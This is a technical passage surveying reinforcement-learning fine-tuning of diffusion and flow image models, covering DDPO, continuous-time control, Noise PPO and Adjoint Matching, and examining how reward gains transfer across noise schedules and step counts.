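Lin and colleagues ran each method once and evaluated it on 256 prompts with one seed. Only one of the seven methods reuses stored step probabilities as DDPO does. The distilled network also takes the start and end of each step as inputs and predicts the average velocity between them, so it can adapt to the step size in a way that Stable Diffusion v1.4 cannot. Some severe failures also don't show up in the averages. For one prompt, a tuned model's 32-step image showed little more than lettering, and its HPSv3 score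 fell from 12.18 to 0.32.

Two projects that did not use policy gradients also changed the step count. *InstructVideo* (2023) fine-tuned a video model with 20 DDIM steps and still found higher rewards than the base model's at 50. *TextCraftor* (2024) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion's text encoder, with 25 DDIM steps as the default. At 50 steps, the aesthetic score rose from 5.88 to 6.02, while PickScore and HPSv2 fell slightly. Switching the solver to PNDM at 25 steps lowered the aesthetic score to 5.10. These figures do not show how much of the gain was retained, because the untuned model's scores under the same settings are missing, but they suggest that changing the solver can matter more than doubling the steps. Sheng and colleagues ran DDPO at raised noise levels, which tests a different change.

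### Treating the score as the action

Zhao and colleagues' remedy is to define the problem in continuous time. They write generation as

dx = [f(x, t) + g(t)² a] dt + g(t) dB

where f is the known part of the drift and a is the action. In a pretrained model, a is the network's score. During training, the method draws a from a Gaussian centered on the network's output μ_θ(x, t), with a variance chosen for exploration. The action is now the score at one moment instead of the next image, so its probability does not contain Δt.

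The objective is the usual KL-penalized reward, and Zhao and colleagues turn its KL term into a running cost:

E ∫ ½ g(t)² |μ_θ(x, t) − μ_pre(x, t)|² dt

The penalty is an integral that grows whenever the tuned score differs from the pretrained one, and computing it requires only the two networks' outputs along generated paths. The paper's theorem states that this integral equals the KL divergence between the two models' final images, but the proof shows only that it is an upper bound on that divergence. The integral measures how far the whole generation path has moved, and some of that movement may have little effect on the final image.

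In the one-dimensional Gaussian model with η = 1 and T = 5, adding a constant u to the drift gives a running cost of 1.25u². It shifts the final distribution by 0.993u, which is a KL divergence of 0.49u². The running cost therefore penalizes this change about two and a half times as heavily as the stated objective would.

The method also assigns credit differently from DDPO. A second network, the value network, estimates the reward a noisy image will eventually receive, minus future penalties. An action gets credit if it moves the image in a direction that raises this estimate, so actions in the same run can receive different credit. Zhao and colleagues start from the reward model's score for the predicted clean image and add a learned correction that disappears at the end of generation. In their comparison of value-network designs, this reduced the mean squared error from 2.63 to 0.29.

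Zhao and colleagues argue that the framework works with any solver because the objective and the action probabilities are defined without a time grid. The solver is needed only to simulate paths and estimate the integrals. DDPO, by contrast, needs the density of each complete solver step. They note that computing this density for a higher-order method such as Heun's would require solving a high-dimensional root-finding problem at every step.

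Checkpoints of Stable Diffusion v1.5 fine-tuned on ImageReward were evaluated at 25, 50 and 100 steps. After 20 epochs of training, the three reward curves "almost always overlap", so the reward gap between step counts was small. The fraction of the reward gain retained when the step count changes could still differ from 1 if the untuned model scored differently at each step count.

The comparison with DDPO is also uncontrolled. The DDPO test used Stable Diffusion v1.4 and a single prompt, while the continuous-time test used v1.5 and added a KL penalty and a value network. Any of these differences could have made the gain more stable. The continuous-time test varied only the step count, so the case for compatibility with other solvers is still only theoretical.

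In practice, training still simulates paths with finite steps. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the resulting error and expect it to shrink as the steps get smaller. Their other experiment suggests that the error can matter. They fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 model to produce better images in 10 steps, with a reward based on how closely its samples matched the data. The base model had already learned to approximate the data's score, so much of any improvement probably came from compensating for the coarse steps. A model trained with a continuous-time objective can still adapt to coarse steps if its training paths are coarse.

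The idea first appeared in *Scores as Actions* (2024), an earlier version of the paper. *A Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning Framework for Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) extends it to models that generate discrete symbols, such as text. In these models, random jumps between symbols replace the continuous equation.

### Training only the starting noise

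Another way to keep the time grid out of the action probabilities is to make the starting noise the only action. *A Minimalist Method for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Miao, Poupart and colleagues, 2025) does this with Noise PPO, which keeps the diffusion model frozen. A separate network with about 187 million parameters takes the prompt and outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian, which is sampled to get the starting noise. PPO trains this network to make starting noise that led to high rewards more likely, while a KL penalty keeps the distribution close to standard Gaussian noise.

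The probability of a starting noise sample does not depend on the step count, but its reward does, because the sampler turns the noise into an image. Miao and colleagues trained with four steps on a latent consistency model (LCM), a few-step model distilled from Stable Diffusion v1.5. The reward combined the aesthetic score, PickScore and HPSv2. They also applied the method to SDXL-Turbo, another few-step model. The table shows results on PartiPrompts, a set of 1,632 prompts, with HPSv2 multiplied by 100. "Zero start" means that the noise network initially produced standard Gaussian noise, and "random start" means that the network's output layer began with random weights.

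| Model and score | Standard noise | Noise PPO, zero start | Noise PPO, random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCM, aesthetic | 5.86 | 5.88 | 5.96 |
| LCM, PickScore | 21.89 | 22.00 | 21.99 |
| LCM, HPSv2 | 27.54 | 27.70 | 27.55 |
| SDXL-Turbo, aesthetic | 5.704 | 5.772 | 5.774 |
| SDXL-Turbo, PickScore | 22.574 | 22.600 | 22.328 |
| SDXL-Turbo, HPSv2 | 28.779 | 28.819 | 28.476 |

The gains are small, and the random start lowered two of the three scores on SDXL-Turbo. Miao and colleagues also report that DDPO scored 26.76 on HPSv2 for these prompts, below untuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 at 27.07. DDPO has no gain to carry over on prompts like these, so a broader version of Zhao and colleagues' test would need prompts on which training clearly worked.

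Miao and colleagues then ran LCM with step counts not used in training, averaging over ten seeds. Noise PPO outperformed standard noise at every step count, but the gain was largest at few steps and mostly shrank as they added more. The exception was the aesthetic score, on which the random-start version kept a substantial lead at every step count.

Miao and colleagues' explanation is that the starting noise strongly influences the image when there are few steps, and that repeated denoising gradually reduces this influence. This makes sense for samplers that add fresh noise, but not for an exact ODE. They describe their sampler as deterministic, but the standard multi-step sampler for LCM adds fresh noise to the predicted clean image between steps, so each extra step can weaken the influence of the starting noise. Extra steps may also fix some of the same flaws that well-chosen starting noise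 avoids, leaving Noise PPO less to improve.

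## Adjoint Matching and the noise schedule that permits later changes

A training objective without a step size still depends on how much noise the sampler adds during training. In the Gaussian example, only training at η = 1 gave the right outputs at every sampling noise level, and Domingo-Enrich and colleagues proved that this holds for KL-penalized fine-tuning in general. They also designed Adjoint Matching, a training method for this noise schedule, and tested the resulting text-to-image models with and without noise at five step counts.

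### Fine-tuning as a control problem

Let σ(t) = ηg(t) be the sampler's noise, where η may now vary with time, and let b(x, t) be the sampler's whole drift when it runs the base model. Fine-tuning adds a learned push u, called the control:

dX = [b(X, t) + σ(t) u(X, t)] dt + σ(t) dB

The best control minimizes

E[∫₀¹ ½|u(X, t)|² dt − r(X₁)]

where X₁ is the finished output and r already includes the factor 1/β. As in the Gaussian example, the penalty applies to whole paths. Girsanov's theorem, which compares the probabilities that two such equations give to the same path, shows that the average of the integral equals the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and base paths when both start from the same noise. Training can change where each starting noise leads, but not how often each starting noise occurs, because X₀ is always standard Gaussian noise.

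This restriction biases the result. For a given starting noise x₀, the best control multiplies the probability of each output by exp(r) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The joint distribution of starting noise and output becomes

p*(x₀, x₁) = p_base(x₀, x₁) exp(r(x₁)) / z(x₀), with z(x₀) = E[exp(r(X₁)) | X₀ = x₀]

Without z(x₀), the outputs would follow the tilted distribution. Dividing by z(x₀) gives less weight to starting noises that already tended to produce high rewards. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call this the initial value function bias, because −log z(x₀) is the control problem's value function at t = 0, meaning the lowest achievable cost.

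Suppose there are two equally likely starting noises, A and B, and two outputs, one good and one bad. The base sampler turns A into the good output 90% of the time and B into the good output 10% of the time. If exp(r) is 4 for the good output and 1 for the bad one, the tilted distribution gives the good output a probability of 80%. The best control raises the probability of the good output to 97% when sampling starts from A but only to 31% when it starts from B, for an average of 64%. With no noise, the control has no effect because the equation multiplies it by σ = 0.

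Other researchers have tried to remove the bias by learning a new distribution for the starting noise, which requires an extra model. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues change the noise schedule instead.

### Schedules that forget the starting noise

If the base sampler's output is independent of its starting noise, z(x₀) is the same for every x₀ and the bias disappears. In the two-noise example, A and B would each lead to the good output half the time, and the control would raise both probabilities to exactly 80%.

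Proposition 1 of Domingo-Enrich and colleagues describes the schedules with this property. Write σ² = g² + χ, where χ(t) is any departure from the standard noise. The sampler is memoryless if and only if, for every later time t,

α_{t′} exp(−∫_{t′}^{t} χ(s) / (2β_s²) ds) → 0 as t′ → 0

Here α and β are the weights of the clean example and the noise in the noising recipe. Rearranging the condition shows that the noise variance σ² must add up to infinity over every interval that begins at t = 0, however short. On the straight line, g² = 2(1 − t)/t meets this condition, and so does any fixed positive multiple of it.

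A constant σ = 1 leaves the output correlated with the starting noise. For standard normal data on the straight line, the correlation is exp(−π/4) ≈ 0.46. With the linear reward a·x from the exactly solvable model, the best control then moves the mean output by only 0.79a, even under the training sampler.

In *Physics-Constrained Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Models for Generation and Inverse Problems*, Tauberschmidt, Fellenz and colleagues (2025) use the freedom that Proposition 1 allows. They fine-tune models of physical systems so that the outputs obey known equations, training with σ² = (1 − κ)g², where 0 ≤ κ < 1. The smaller noise stabilizes training, and the sampler's output is still independent of its starting noise.

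### Why only one schedule transfers

A noise schedule that makes the final sample independent of the starting noise guarantees correct outputs only when sampling uses that same schedule. The outputs stay correct under every later change of schedule if the network equals the true score of the noised tilted data. Theorem 1 states that training must use σ = g to guarantee that the network equals this score.

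The reason is that, at σ = g, generation exactly reverses the noising process. Given the final output x₁, the state at time t is therefore αₜx₁ plus Gaussian noise of scale βₜ, whatever the data distribution is. Let k(x | x₁) be the density of that state and pₜ the density of the base model's samples at time t. Bayes' rule gives

pₜ(x) E[exp(r(X₁)) | Xₜ = x] = ∫ k(x | x₁) p_base(x₁) exp(r(x₁)) dx₁

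Apart from a constant, the right-hand side is the density of the tilted data after noising. Taking the logarithm of both sides and then the gradient gives

∇ log E[exp(r(X₁)) | Xₜ = x] = s_tilt(x, t) − s_base(x, t)

As in the Gaussian example, the best extra drift is σ² times the left-hand side. The sampler multiplies the network's score by ½(σ² + g²), which equals σ² when σ = g, so the network's score must shift by exactly s_tilt − s_base. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues reach the same result by showing that the log-ratio of the two noised densities obeys the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, which determines the value function of a control problem.

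For any other schedule, the network's shift is

[2σ² / (σ² + g²)] ∇ log E[exp(r(X₁)) | Xₜ = x]

Near the end of generation, the current state almost determines the output, so the gradient is close to ∇r, the correct shift, under any schedule. The fraction multiplying the gradient must therefore be 1, which requires σ = g. If σ is constant, g falls to zero while σ does not, and the network's final shift is twice the correct size. Earlier in generation, the expectation also depends on the schedule, which adds another error.

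*The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) takes the theorem to mean that training with any non-memoryless schedule locks a model to that schedule. It also calls σ = g the unique memoryless schedule on the straight line, but Proposition 1 allows many. The distinction matters because the schedules of Tauberschmidt and colleagues with κ > 0 are memoryless but still lock the network to its training schedule. At κ = 0.5 (η ≈ 0.71), the optimal network in the Gaussian example overshoots the target mean by a third under ODE sampling.

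Below, "the memoryless schedule" means σ = g.

### The Adjoint Matching loss

The gradient of log E[exp(r(X₁)) | Xₜ = x] can't be computed directly for an image model, so Adjoint Matching estimates the optimal control from generated paths in three steps.

It first generates images with the current network under the memoryless schedule. On the straight line, with v as the network's velocity, the equation is

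dX = [2v(X, t) − X/t] dt + √(2(1 − t)/t) dB

It then computes the gradient of the reward at each finished image and carries it back through time. Starting from ã₁ = −∇r(X₁), each backward step of size h is

ãₜ₋ₕ = ãₜ + h ãₜᵀ ∇[2v_base(Xₜ, t) − Xₜ/t]

The vector ãₜ measures how a small change in the state at time t would change the negative reward if the base model's drift carried that change to the end. Finally, the method updates the network to reduce

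Σₜ |(2/σ(t)) (v_tuned(Xₜ, t) − v_base(Xₜ, t)) + σ(t) ãₜ|²

Minimizing the loss moves the change in velocity towards −½σ²ãₜ. Each update treats the paths and the vectors ãₜ as fixed, so the method need not differentiate through the whole generation process. It then generates new paths with the updated network and repeats the update.

The exact gradient of the control objective also contains terms that depend on the derivative of the control. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues show that these terms average to zero at the optimum and omit them, which reduces the method's computation and can reduce its variance. The optimal control remains the only critical point of the average loss. Unlike DDPO, Adjoint Matching needs a differentiable reward.

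### Numerical trouble at the start

The memoryless schedule has infinite noise at t = 0, so the sampler cannot use it exactly. At t = 1, σ is zero, so computing the loss would require dividing by zero. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues replace t with t + δ in the denominators and 1 − t with 1 − t + ε in the noise. Beltran-Velez and colleagues give δ = ε = Δt, one step of the time grid, as the practical choice. The offset schedule is no longer exactly memoryless, but at 40 steps the remaining correlation with the starting noise is only a few hundredths for standard normal data.

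Discretization causes a larger problem. With these offsets, the first Euler–Maruyama step is

X_Δt = 2v(X₀, 0) Δt + √(2(1 + Δt)) ξ

where ξ is fresh standard Gaussian noise. The step subtracts the whole starting noise and replaces it with noise of variance 2.05 at 40 steps. If the data have variance 1, the correct variance at that time is 0.95. The network therefore receives inputs with more than twice the variance it saw in pretraining, and it receives them on every path.

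Beltran-Velez and colleagues measured this early surge on four image models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their solver holds the network's velocity fixed during a step and solves the rest of the equation exactly. This brings the variance after the first step to about 0.97, and each step still needs only one network evaluation. They used Adjoint Matching with a reward from a discriminator, a network trained to tell real images from generated ones. On JiT, a model that generates pixels directly, the new solver reached about the same training reward with 50 steps as with 100. With 50 Euler–Maruyama steps the reward barely improved, and even with 100 it stayed below both runs with the new solver.

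### Results with and without noise

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues tested Adjoint Matching on a flow model that generates 512 × 512 images from text. The reward was ImageReward multiplied by a weight λ of 1,000, 2,500 or 12,500. They fine-tuned with 40 steps under the memoryless schedule, repeated each training run three times with different sets of 40,000 prompts, and evaluated each run on 1,000 test prompts. The table gives the results at λ = 12,500 with 40 generation steps. ClipScore measures how well an image matches its prompt, and HPSv2 scores are multiplied by 100.

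| Score | Base, memoryless | Tuned, memoryless | Base, ODE | Tuned, ODE | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | −1.384 | 0.882 | −0.920 | 0.778 | 0.75 |
| ClipScore | 24.15 | 30.62 | 28.32 | 31.65 | 0.51 |
| PickScore | 17.25 | 19.50 | 18.15 | 19.76 | 0.72 |
| HPSv2 | 16.19 | 24.95 | 17.89 | 24.49 | 0.75 |

The theorem predicts a retained gain of 1. If the errors in the four ImageReward averages are independent, the measured 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.04, so chance does not explain the shortfall. The retained gain in ImageReward was similar at the weaker reward weights (0.71 for λ = 1,000 and 0.74 for λ = 2,500).

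Yet the tuned model's ClipScore is higher under the ODE than under the memoryless sampler used in training. The base model already scored 4.17 points higher under the ODE, because 40 steps are too few for the memoryless sampler. Fine-tuning raised the score by 6.47 points under the memoryless sampler and 3.33 under the ODE, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. Much of the gain under the memoryless sampler probably came from correcting errors that did not occur under the ODE.

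### Separating noise from step count

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues also ran the same fine-tuned models with other step counts, which makes it possible to test this explanation. The ClipScores at λ = 12,500 were:

| Steps | Base, memoryless | Tuned, memoryless | Base, ODE | Tuned, ODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.99 | 17.12 | 26.26 | 31.36 |
| 20 | 14.58 | 25.07 | 27.92 | 31.70 |
| 40 | 24.15 | 30.62 | 28.32 | 31.65 |
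| 100 | 27.83 | 31.23 | 28.65 | 31.64 |
| 200 | 28.37 | 31.33 | 28.50 | 31.61 |

At 200 steps, the base model scores almost the same with and without noise, as theory predicts for a well-trained base model. The ODE gain is 3.11 and the memoryless gain is 2.96, a ratio of 1.05. ImageReward shows the same pattern. Its ratio of ODE gain to memoryless gain at the same step count rises from 0.75 at 40 steps to 0.94 at 100 and 0.95 at 200. The last ratio has a standard error of about 0.06, so it is consistent with the theorem's prediction.

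If a user instead keeps the memoryless noise and only raises the step count from 40 to 200, the ImageReward gain falls from 2.27 to 1.72. That is a retained gain of 0.76, almost the same as after switching to the ODE at 40 steps. The gain shrinks because the base model improves from −1.384 to −0.848, while the tuned model's score hardly changes (0.882 to 0.869). Most of the apparent loss from removing the noise therefore comes from the effect of coarse steps on the base model.

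With fewer steps, the results depend heavily on the noise. With 10 memoryless steps, the tuned model's ImageReward was −2.104, little better than the base model's −2.279. With 10 noiseless ODE steps it was 0.607, a gain of 1.99 over the base model with the same sampler and step count, and a retained gain of 0.88. A model trained on 40 noisy steps can work well with 10 noiseless ones, although its scores are somewhat lower than at 40. Above 40 steps, the ODE scores are almost flat.

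Part of this stability may have little to do with the theorem. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues compared Adjoint Matching with DRaFT, which differentiates the reward through the sampler's last steps and has no KL penalty. When they trained and sampled DRaFT-1, the version that uses only the final step, without noise, its ImageReward stayed between 1.222 and 1.255 from 10 to 200 steps, even though no theorem guarantees this. They trained a separate DRaFT-1 model for each noise schedule and sampled it only with that schedule, so these results do not show whether its gains survive a change of noise.

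DRaFT-1 scored higher than Adjoint Matching on ImageReward, but its images for the same prompt were more alike. With 40 ODE steps, Adjoint Matching scored higher on ClipScore (31.65 vs. 30.95), slightly higher on HPSv2 (24.49 vs. 24.37), and much higher on a measure of diversity (37.24 vs. 27.39). With 10 ODE steps, it kept a clear lead only in diversity, while DRaFT-1 was slightly ahead on ClipScore and more than a point ahead on HPSv2.

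### How far the theorem reaches

Theorem 1 assumes a perfect base model, an exact optimum and infinitely small steps. The 200-step results suggest that its conclusion can hold approximately when the first two conditions fail. The networks in this experiment were not at the optimum, because at λ = 12,500 a different learning rate and optimizer setting raised ImageReward under memoryless sampling from 0.882 to 1.130 with the same objective.

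Two other methods show how much the choice of training method matters. The continuous adjoint method follows the gradient of the continuous-time objective, while the discrete adjoint method differentiates through the 40 solver steps. Both aim for the same optimum as Adjoint Matching, apart from solver error, and Domingo-Enrich and colleagues gave all three methods similar computing time. Under memoryless sampling, ImageReward reached only −0.448 with the continuous method and −0.557 with the discrete method. Their retained gains under the ODE were about 0.72 and 0.45, respectively. The discrete method's lower retained gain fits the idea that differentiating through coarse steps trains a network to compensate for them, but with only three runs per method, the difference could be due to chance.

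Beltran-Velez and colleagues give a bound that helps describe what "near the optimum" has to mean under ODE sampling. Suppose a network's velocity is within e of the exact velocity at every point and time. For a reward between 0 and 1, the mean reward then differs from the exact one by at most

e L_r (exp(L_v) − 1) / L_v

L_r limits how fast the reward changes with the image, and L_v limits how fast the exact velocity changes. At L_v = 3, the factor multiplying e L_r is already 6.4. As with total variation distance, a small average error is not enough here. Beltran-Velez and colleagues construct networks whose average error on noised data is arbitrarily small but whose ODE outputs still receive low rewards, because an early mistake takes the sampler to places where the network is wrong. Training losses are averages, so a low loss on noisy training paths does not prove that the ODE will work.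 When Beltran-Velez and colleagues fine-tuned with the memoryless schedule, they found small but "non-negligible" differences between ODE and noisy sampling.

Sheng and colleagues report that η = 1.2 works well in practice, although a strict reading of the theorem would imply using η = 1 in every case.

The theorem also doesn't cover classifier-free guidance. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues fine-tuned only the network's prediction with the prompt, not its prediction without the prompt, and they describe combining the two as unprincipled. Adding guidance with weight 1 in their formula, where 0 means no guidance, raised the tuned model's ImageReward under the ODE from 0.778 to 0.985 but reduced diversity from 37.24 to 28.86.

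### Training without noise

If users will only ever sample with the ODE, training with very large noise may seem unnecessary. Guo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching*, make this argument and train with the ODE itself. They add the control directly to the velocity, so it still has an effect when there is no noise:

dX/dt = v_base(X, t) + u(X, t)

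The objective is the reward minus a running penalty f(|u|) on the control u. For f = |u|²/(2λ), the best control at each moment is λ times the reward gradient carried back along the path. f can also use higher powers of |u|, which spread the control more evenly over the later part of generation.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not produce the exact tilted distribution. In return, it avoids the very large noise at the start, and they report much faster convergence. Their penalty is no longer a KL divergence, so λ has a different meaning.

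In the Gaussian example, with the straight line, standard normal data, reward a·x and λ = 1, the best deterministic control moves the mean output by (π/2)a ≈ 1.57a, compared with a for the tilted distribution. Under the memoryless schedule, the same network moves it by 2a. Adjusting λ can correct the mean for either sampler but not for both, because the second shift is always 4/π ≈ 1.27 times the first. A model trained this way is therefore tied to the ODE, much as a model trained with constant noise is tied to that noise. This restriction is reasonable for someone who never adds noise.

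Guo and colleagues also save time by carrying the reward gradient back through only the last few steps. On FLUX.2-Klein, a text-to-image model with 4 billion parameters, this reduces the time per update from 345 seconds to 32. The shortcut also works when training is noisy. When they applied it to the last 10 steps of a noisy version of Adjoint Matching on SiT-XL/2, a smaller image model, the HPSv2 score rose from 0.183 to 0.319, compared with 0.296 for DRaFT-1.

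The justification for stopping the backward pass early is a one-dimensional Gaussian example in which the control is strongest at t = q/(1 + q), where q is the variance of the starting noise divided by that of the data. The peak is at t = 0.9, close to the end, when q = 9, but at t = 0.5 when q = 1. Stopping early is therefore safest where the data vary much less than the noise. It also means the loss doesn't cover the network's behavior at earlier times, although training can still change that behavior through the shared weights.

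## Measured gaps between noisy training and noiseless generation

Developers who fine-tune with reinforcement learning usually train with noise and generate without it. In October 2025, Sheng and colleagues studied this change. They proved bounds on how much it can lower the reward, then fine-tuned two text-to-image models with noise and scored images generated with and without it. In their Gaussian examples, the drop in reward vanishes at every training noise level, which seems to contradict the theorem that only the memoryless schedule (η = 1) makes later changes safe.

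### What the theorems compare

Let J_SDE be the fine-tuned model's mean reward under its noisy training sampler, J_ODE its mean reward without noise, and J_REF the base model's mean reward under the training noise. The reward gap is |J_ODE − J_SDE|. Sheng and colleagues define the improvement as J_ODE − J_REF, which reflects changes in both the weights and the sampler. In one of their experiments, this improvement is 0.376, while the gain is 0.533 when both the base and fine-tuned models are sampled without noise.

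Their theorems use one-dimensional data with distribution N(0,1) and the reward r(x) = −(x − 1)², which is highest at x = 1. Training uses the usual KL-penalized objective, with the penalty on finished outputs only. The variance-preserving example has the forward process

dX = −tX dt + √(2t) dB

This is the exactly solvable model from earlier with its clock relabelled, so that noise time t here corresponds to t²/2 there. The network may add only one kind of shift to the base score:

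c · e^(−s²/2)

Here s is the remaining noise time and c is a single number that training chooses. If the sampler then runs at any scale η′, the output has variance 1 and mean

c · (1 − e^(−(1 + η′²)T²/2))

For large T, this is c. The best mean under the penalized objective is m* = 1/(1 + β/2), and training sets c so that the noisy sampler reaches m* exactly. The ODE's mean is slightly below m* because the ODE retains more of the error from starting at pure noise.

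The theorem bounds the resulting gap by about e^(−T²)/2, but its proof ends with e^(−T²/2)/2, which is correct. For example, at T = 2, β = 2 and η = 1, the exact gap is 0.063, which is within the proof's bound of 0.068 but exceeds the theorem's bound of 0.009.

For the variance-exploding example, dX = √(2t) dB, the bound is about 1/(2T). It shrinks much more slowly because this process never scales the data down. The data's mean becomes small only relative to the growing noise, so starting from noise centered on zero leaves an error of order 1/T in the ODE's output.

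Sheng and colleagues also state that the improvement approaches at least 1 as T grows. Their formulas, however, give 1 − (1 − m*)², which is 0.75 at β = 2 and reaches 1 only without a penalty.

A corollary extends the gap bounds to mixtures of Gaussians in many dimensions, provided every component has identity covariance and a mean orthogonal to the direction of the reward's peak. The mixture is then a single Gaussian along that direction, and the control acts only along it, so the corollary does not cover fine-tuning that has to move probability between separate clusters.

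### Why the Gaussian gap vanishes at every noise level

The result follows from the form of the shift that the network can learn. Noising N(c,1) for a time s gives N(c·e^(−s²/2), 1), whose score is −x + c·e^(−s²/2). The network has this same form, so for any learned c it is the true score of N(c,1) at every noise level, and a true score gives the same outputs for every η. The variance-exploding example has the same property. Sheng and colleagues' choice of network family therefore guarantees the invariance before training begins.

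The restriction also prevents the network from reaching the tilted distribution. With this reward, the tilted distribution has mean m* and variance β/(β + 2), but the restricted network can only shift the mean. At β = 2, the target is N(0.5, 0.5), but the network produces N(0.5, 1).

If the network can instead change its score freely, and the penalty covers the whole generation path, the calculation from the exactly solvable model applies to this reward too. The best score shift becomes

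[2η²/(1 + η²)] · k w(1 − wy) / (1 + k(1 − w²)), with k = 2/β and w = e^(−η²s²/2)

where y is the current state. For long T, the training sampler then produces the tilted distribution at every positive η. Running the same network as an ODE gives a Gaussian with variance (1 + k)^(−2/(1 + η²)), which is correct only at η = 1. The table gives the ODE results at β = 2. The base model's mean reward is −2 and the training sampler's is −0.75 in every row.

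| Training scale η | Mean, ODE | Variance, ODE | Mean reward, ODE | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.33 | −0.42 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.75 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 0.43 | 0.57 | −0.90 | 0.88 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.65 | −1.10 | 0.72 |

The gap at η = 1.2 is 0.15, and a longer T does not reduce it, so the two theorems are compatible. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues describe the best network when training can choose any, while Sheng and colleagues describe the best among those that already transfer.

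Sheng and colleagues also remark that J_ODE is at least J_REF for all models because the tuned network is optimal, but this doesn't follow. The network maximizes the objective for noisy samples, so optimality guarantees only that J_SDE is at least J_REF.

A counterexample exists even at η = 1. It uses the linear reward a·x from the exactly solvable model, with the model's original clock and β = 1. The network pushes samples by −1.5a when noise time 5 remains and by 0.51a just before the end. The noisy sampler doubles both pushes, but the early one then shrinks by a factor of e^(−5) ≈ 0.007, so the mean output is a. The output distribution is exactly the tilted one, so no network can score higher on an objective that penalizes only finished outputs. In the ODE, the early push does not shrink, and the mean output is 0.51a − 1.5a = −0.99a, which has a lower reward than the base model's mean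 of zero.

Real training is unlikely to find such a network, and a penalty on the whole path would rule it out. But the network's existence shows that the paper's objective does not determine the ODE's reward at all.

According to the same remark, the ODE does better than the noisy sampler for the Gaussian models and for DDPO, but worse for MixGRPO, a method described below. In the experiments, the ODE does worse for DDPO and better for MixGRPO. By the formulas, it also does slightly worse in the variance-preserving example whenever there is a penalty.

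### The general bound

For data that are not Gaussian, Sheng and colleagues bound the Wasserstein distance W₂ between the noisy and noiseless outputs of one network:

W₂ ≤ C · max(η, η²) · √(1 + A)

If the reward changes by at most K per unit of distance between two images, the reward gap is at most K times this. The proof takes T = 1 and mainly assumes that the network's score is Lipschitz with constant L, meaning it changes by at most L per unit of distance, and that the score's mean squared size along the noisy path stays below A.

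The proof starts both samplers from the same noise and tracks u, the mean squared distance between their paths. Fresh noise increases u at a rate proportional to η², and the extra score term adds at most a multiple of η⁴A. Any existing gap between the paths can also grow at a rate that depends on L. Grönwall's inequality turns these limits on u's growth rate into a bound on u at the end of generation, and the square root of that final u bounds W₂.

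The constant C depends on L and on the largest value of the noising rate g. The proof leaves part of C unspecified, and the rest grows exponentially with L. Sheng and colleagues do not estimate L or A for an image model, so the bound gives no number to compare with a measured gap.

Bounding the gap by comparing noisy and noiseless paths that share a starting noise has a more basic limitation. For the perfect base model on N(0,1), the noisy and noiseless outputs have the same distribution, so W₂ is zero. But the ODE returns its starting noise, while a long noisy run ends almost independent of it, so the paired outputs differ by about √2 in root mean square. Any bound derived this way must be at least that large. It can therefore stay large even when fine-tuning transfers perfectly, and it can't be used to tell whether a network is safe to run without noise.

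In the October 2025 version of the paper, Sheng and colleagues derived a bound that grows linearly in η by assuming that the known part f of the forward drift pushes nearby points apart at some minimum rate. Neither of their Gaussian examples meets this condition, because f is zero in the variance-exploding case and pulls points together in the variance-preserving one. The revised bound drops the assumption.

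Sheng and colleagues still prove linear growth in η under a different condition, that the score pulls any two points together with a strength κ greater than 1 at every noise level. With variance-preserving noise, heavily noised data approach a standard Gaussian, for which κ is exactly 1. The bound has κ − 1 in its denominator, so it can be very loose even where the condition holds.

In an appendix, Sheng and colleagues add a term for finite steps that shrinks as the fourth root of the step size, so halving the step lowers it by only about 16%. The term comes from a guarantee for a noisy sampler. They apply that guarantee to the ODE as well, although ODE guarantees generally need stronger conditions on the score.

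### Adding more noise than DDPM

Testing η = 1.2 or 1.5 on a real model requires a sampler that works above the standard noise level. Let n be the noise variance that the image should have after a step, and let ρ be the signal-to-noise ratio before the step divided by the ratio after it, so ρ is less than 1. DDIM supplies σ² of this as fresh noise and the remaining n − σ² from the network's noise estimate. The usual choice is

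σ² = η² n(1 − ρ)

If a step doubles the signal-to-noise ratio, ρ is 0.5. At η = 1.5, the formula then sets the variance of the fresh noise, σ², to 1.125n, which exceeds n, the total noise variance the image should contain. The update fails because it requires the square root of n − σ², which is negative.

Sheng and colleagues instead use generalized DDIM (gDDIM), an existing sampler that sets

σ² = n(1 − ρ^(η²))

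This never exceeds n. In the same example, it gives 0.79n at η = 1.5 and 0.63n at η = 1.2. The two formulas agree at η = 1.

Another option would be to keep the usual formula and cap σ² at n. Sheng and colleagues reject this because it would change the distribution of the outputs. That objection seems too strong, since the DDIM construction allows any amount of fresh noise up to n. The clearer advantage of gDDIM is that each step still corresponds to the chosen η in the continuous equation, so comparing η = 1.2 with η = 1.5 actually compares those two settings.

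### Stable Diffusion after 200 training steps

Sheng and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 with DDPO, using 50 denoising steps and a guidance weight of 5. The prompts were 398 animal names from the ImageNet labels, such as "marmoset" and "Irish terrier". The table shows ImageReward scores after 200 steps of training on ImageReward. Before training, the model scored 0.382 when sampled without noise.

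| Training scale η | Score, ODE | Score, noisy | Reward gap | Gain, ODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.837 | 0.918 | 0.081 | 0.455 |
| 1.2 | 0.915 | 1.031 | 0.116 | 0.533 |
| 1.5 | 0.771 | 0.907 | 0.136 | 0.389 |

The reward gap grows with η, which the general bound allows. But the noisy sampler also scored higher than the ODE before training, and the paper gives no base scores for sampling at η = 1.0 or 1.5, so the increase in the gap may be unrelated to fine-tuning.

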